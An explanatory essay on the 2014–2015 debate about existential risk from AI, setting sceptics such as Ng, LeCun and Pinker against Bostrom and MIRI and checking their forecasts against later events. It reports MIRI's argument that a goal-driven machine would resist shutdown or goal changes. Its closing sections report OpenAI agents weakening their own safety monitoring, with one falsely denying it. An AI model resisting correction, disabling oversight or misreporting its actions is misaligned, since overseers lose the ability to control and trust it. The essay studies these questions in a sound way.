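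Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, but he accepted that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions. Etzioni later surveyed researchers to challenge Bostrom's dates. In response, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* argued that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was influential because it explained the risk clearly, not because of its surveys.

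Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet, gave one of the latest dates for AI but had one of the gloomiest views of its outcome. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control it, he said, "That is like asking if a child can control his parents."

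In the Edge discussion of November 2014, the physicist Lee Smolin objected that the worry rested only on extrapolating Moore's law for computer chips. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, replied within days in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* that it had never argued this. MIRI said that some parts of AI had progressed quickly and others hadn't, and that for most of them nobody had good enough measurements to draw a curve. It added that Bostrom and many of its own staff expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did.

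Musk had made the argument Smolin was attacking. In his deleted comment on the same discussion, he had called progress "close to exponential". Musk, the most famous person warning about AI, and the institute that had studied the danger longest disagreed about whether the speed of progress was a reason to worry.

Yann LeCun, by then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, worried more about exaggeration. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," he wrote in 2013. His worry had some historical basis. Bostrom himself describes two "AI winters", in which funders lost interest after researchers had promised too much, and he notes that the expected date of human-level AI had been receding by about a year every year. But he argues that earlier forecasts failed because the pioneers underestimated the difficulty, and that we can't tell from this how much difficulty remains.

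### Why would a machine want to harm anyone?

Some critics thought worries about AI risk assumed that machines would develop human vices. In May 2015 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, said predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were "simply not realistic" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). The psychologist Steven Pinker argued on Edge that such stories project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, people crave power because of how they evolved, and intelligence is distinct from having desires.

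MIRI agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and said this was why it was concerned. A machine whose only goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a use for every computer on Earth and a reason to remove people who might switch it off, even if it hated no one and wasn't conscious. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had asked what a machine could gain by making its own program unalterable. MIRI answered that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goal if nobody can give it a different one.

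These replies answer the complaint about human vices, but they assume a machine that pursues a single goal without limit. DQN was such a machine within its games, but a translation program was not, at least not in a way that would give it a use for more computers. In 2014, neither side could point to a system capable enough to show which kind of machine further progress would produce.

Kelly also wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI pointed to the trading programs that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital before anyone could react. That case shows how much damage fast software can do, though what the programs did hardly counts as a decision by an AI.

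### Was it too early to do anything?

In his most famous line, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a terrible problem hundreds of years from now, but he didn't know how to work on it productively today. He considered job losses more pressing. Fortune (2016) quotes him repeating the Mars comparison on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began. He added that he didn't object to others forming committees to study the risk, but didn't want to be on one.

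The comparison is better than it may sound, because someone planning housing for Mars in 2015 would have had to guess nearly everything about the colony. Bostrom conceded something similar in his TED talk, saying that some safeguards might be possible only once the machine's design was known. But overpopulation would build up slowly and visibly. If machine intelligence rose quickly after reaching a certain level, people might have no such warning.

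The harm from a delay depends on when advanced AI arrives and how long the safety work takes. MIRI cites a survey in which the most-cited AI researchers gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. We can illustrate this by assuming that the safety work takes 20 years and that the probability rises in a straight line between those two dates.

| Work starts | Work finishes | Chance that human-level AI arrives first |
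| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 2035 | 10% + 40% × 11/26 ≈ 27% |
| 2025 | 2045 | 10% + 40% × 21/26 ≈ 42% |

On these assumptions, waiting ten years adds 15 percentage points to the chance of being too late. If human-level AI is centuries away, as Ng thought possible, waiting ten years doesn't raise that chance. The 20-year figure is invented, though MIRI believed the work would take several decades.

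LeCun thought questions about a runaway machine intelligence were remote enough to be material for science fiction. Pressed to explain his view, he still said that even a very unlikely and distant uprising warranted thought, precautions and guidelines, like the bioethics panels that met before genetic engineering was widely used. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists also presented as a sceptic, compared fears about one of his virtual receptionists to expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747. He still thought that even a small chance of disaster justified some advance work.

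Both statements come from *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post that Scott Alexander published on 22 May 2015 in reply to articles claiming that real experts weren't worried. He listed ten living researchers who had expressed serious views about superintelligence or its risks, including Russell, Richard Sutton, Jürgen Schmidhuber and DeepMind's Shane Legg, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Two days later, Krakovna (2015) recommended the list to FLI's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* and quoted Alexander's rule of including only the most prestigious researchers.

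Alexander chose people because they held such views, so his list shows that some respected researchers were worried, but not how many. In the quotations, the researchers say very little about deep learning, and none of them names AlexNet, DQN or a translation network. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, cites incredible progress in computer vision, but he credits cheap processors and methods based on probability theory, and says he had taken the idea seriously since 2006.

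Alexander thought the sceptics and the believers mostly agreed. In his account, both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and neither wanted panic or a ban on research, though they stressed different points. This is partly true, but it understates the gap, since Ng had said he didn't know how anyone could work on the problem productively. Alexander also acknowledged serious differences over how quickly to act, which depended on whether events could move too fast for people to respond.

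Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, called fears of extinction overblown in 2015 while presenting the company's Atari work. He understood DQN, but he also had a commercial reason to reassure people. He had signed the open letter too, and he and his co-founders had made Google agree to an ethics board. A person can consistently want oversight of a technology and think that talk of extinction goes too far. His co-founders, who had watched the same program learn the same games, differed on timing. Hassabis put the dangerous technology many decades off, while Legg had predicted that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s.

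### Which forecasts time has settled

Several of these statements were specific enough to check against what machines have done since.

| Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Poggio, 2014: describing pictures will take at least 20 more years | Google's network wrote captions a month later |
| Bostrom, 2014: a program might beat the Go champion in about a decade | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 |
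| Walsh, 2015: deep learning may not be good at proving difficult theorems | AI systems now prove major open conjectures |
| Etzioni, 2015: nothing remotely like AI within five to ten years | Wrong on any ordinary reading by 2025 |
| Legg, before mid-2015: machines pass human level in the mid-2020s | Not yet, by Legg's own later estimate |

Etzioni's ten years ended in November 2025. That July, a version of Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Etzioni may have meant a machine that matches people at everything, which didn't exist, but "remotely like" requires much less than that.

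Walsh had expressed a doubt rather than a firm prediction, and the answer is now clear. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a difficult task. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the proof. It has a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it contains a completely new construction.

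Legg's forecast came closer than Hinton's seems likely to. In November 2026, Legg still placed even a minimal form of general AI in the future, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Ng's claim that human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms is harder to judge. The transformer of 2017 was a new design, but it is still a neural network trained by backpropagation, and it grew out of the attention mechanism that researchers in Montreal had published five months before Ng's interview.

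The dispute about motives has better evidence than it had in 2014, but it is still unresolved. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Kelly could no longer write that no AI has made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI had predicted that machines would remove obstacles to their goals, and these cases look like small examples. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, which would fit Pinker's view better, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

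It is also unclear who was right about starting early. Human-level AI did not arrive within a year or two of the first warnings, so researchers had time to study the systems that companies built, as Ng might have hoped. Much of the first round of FLI grants went to methods other than deep learning, which fits his point that it was hard to know what to work on. On the other hand, the survey's 10% date of 2024 has passed, and a company with some of the most capable systems still can't fully explain why its agents interfered with their own monitoring.
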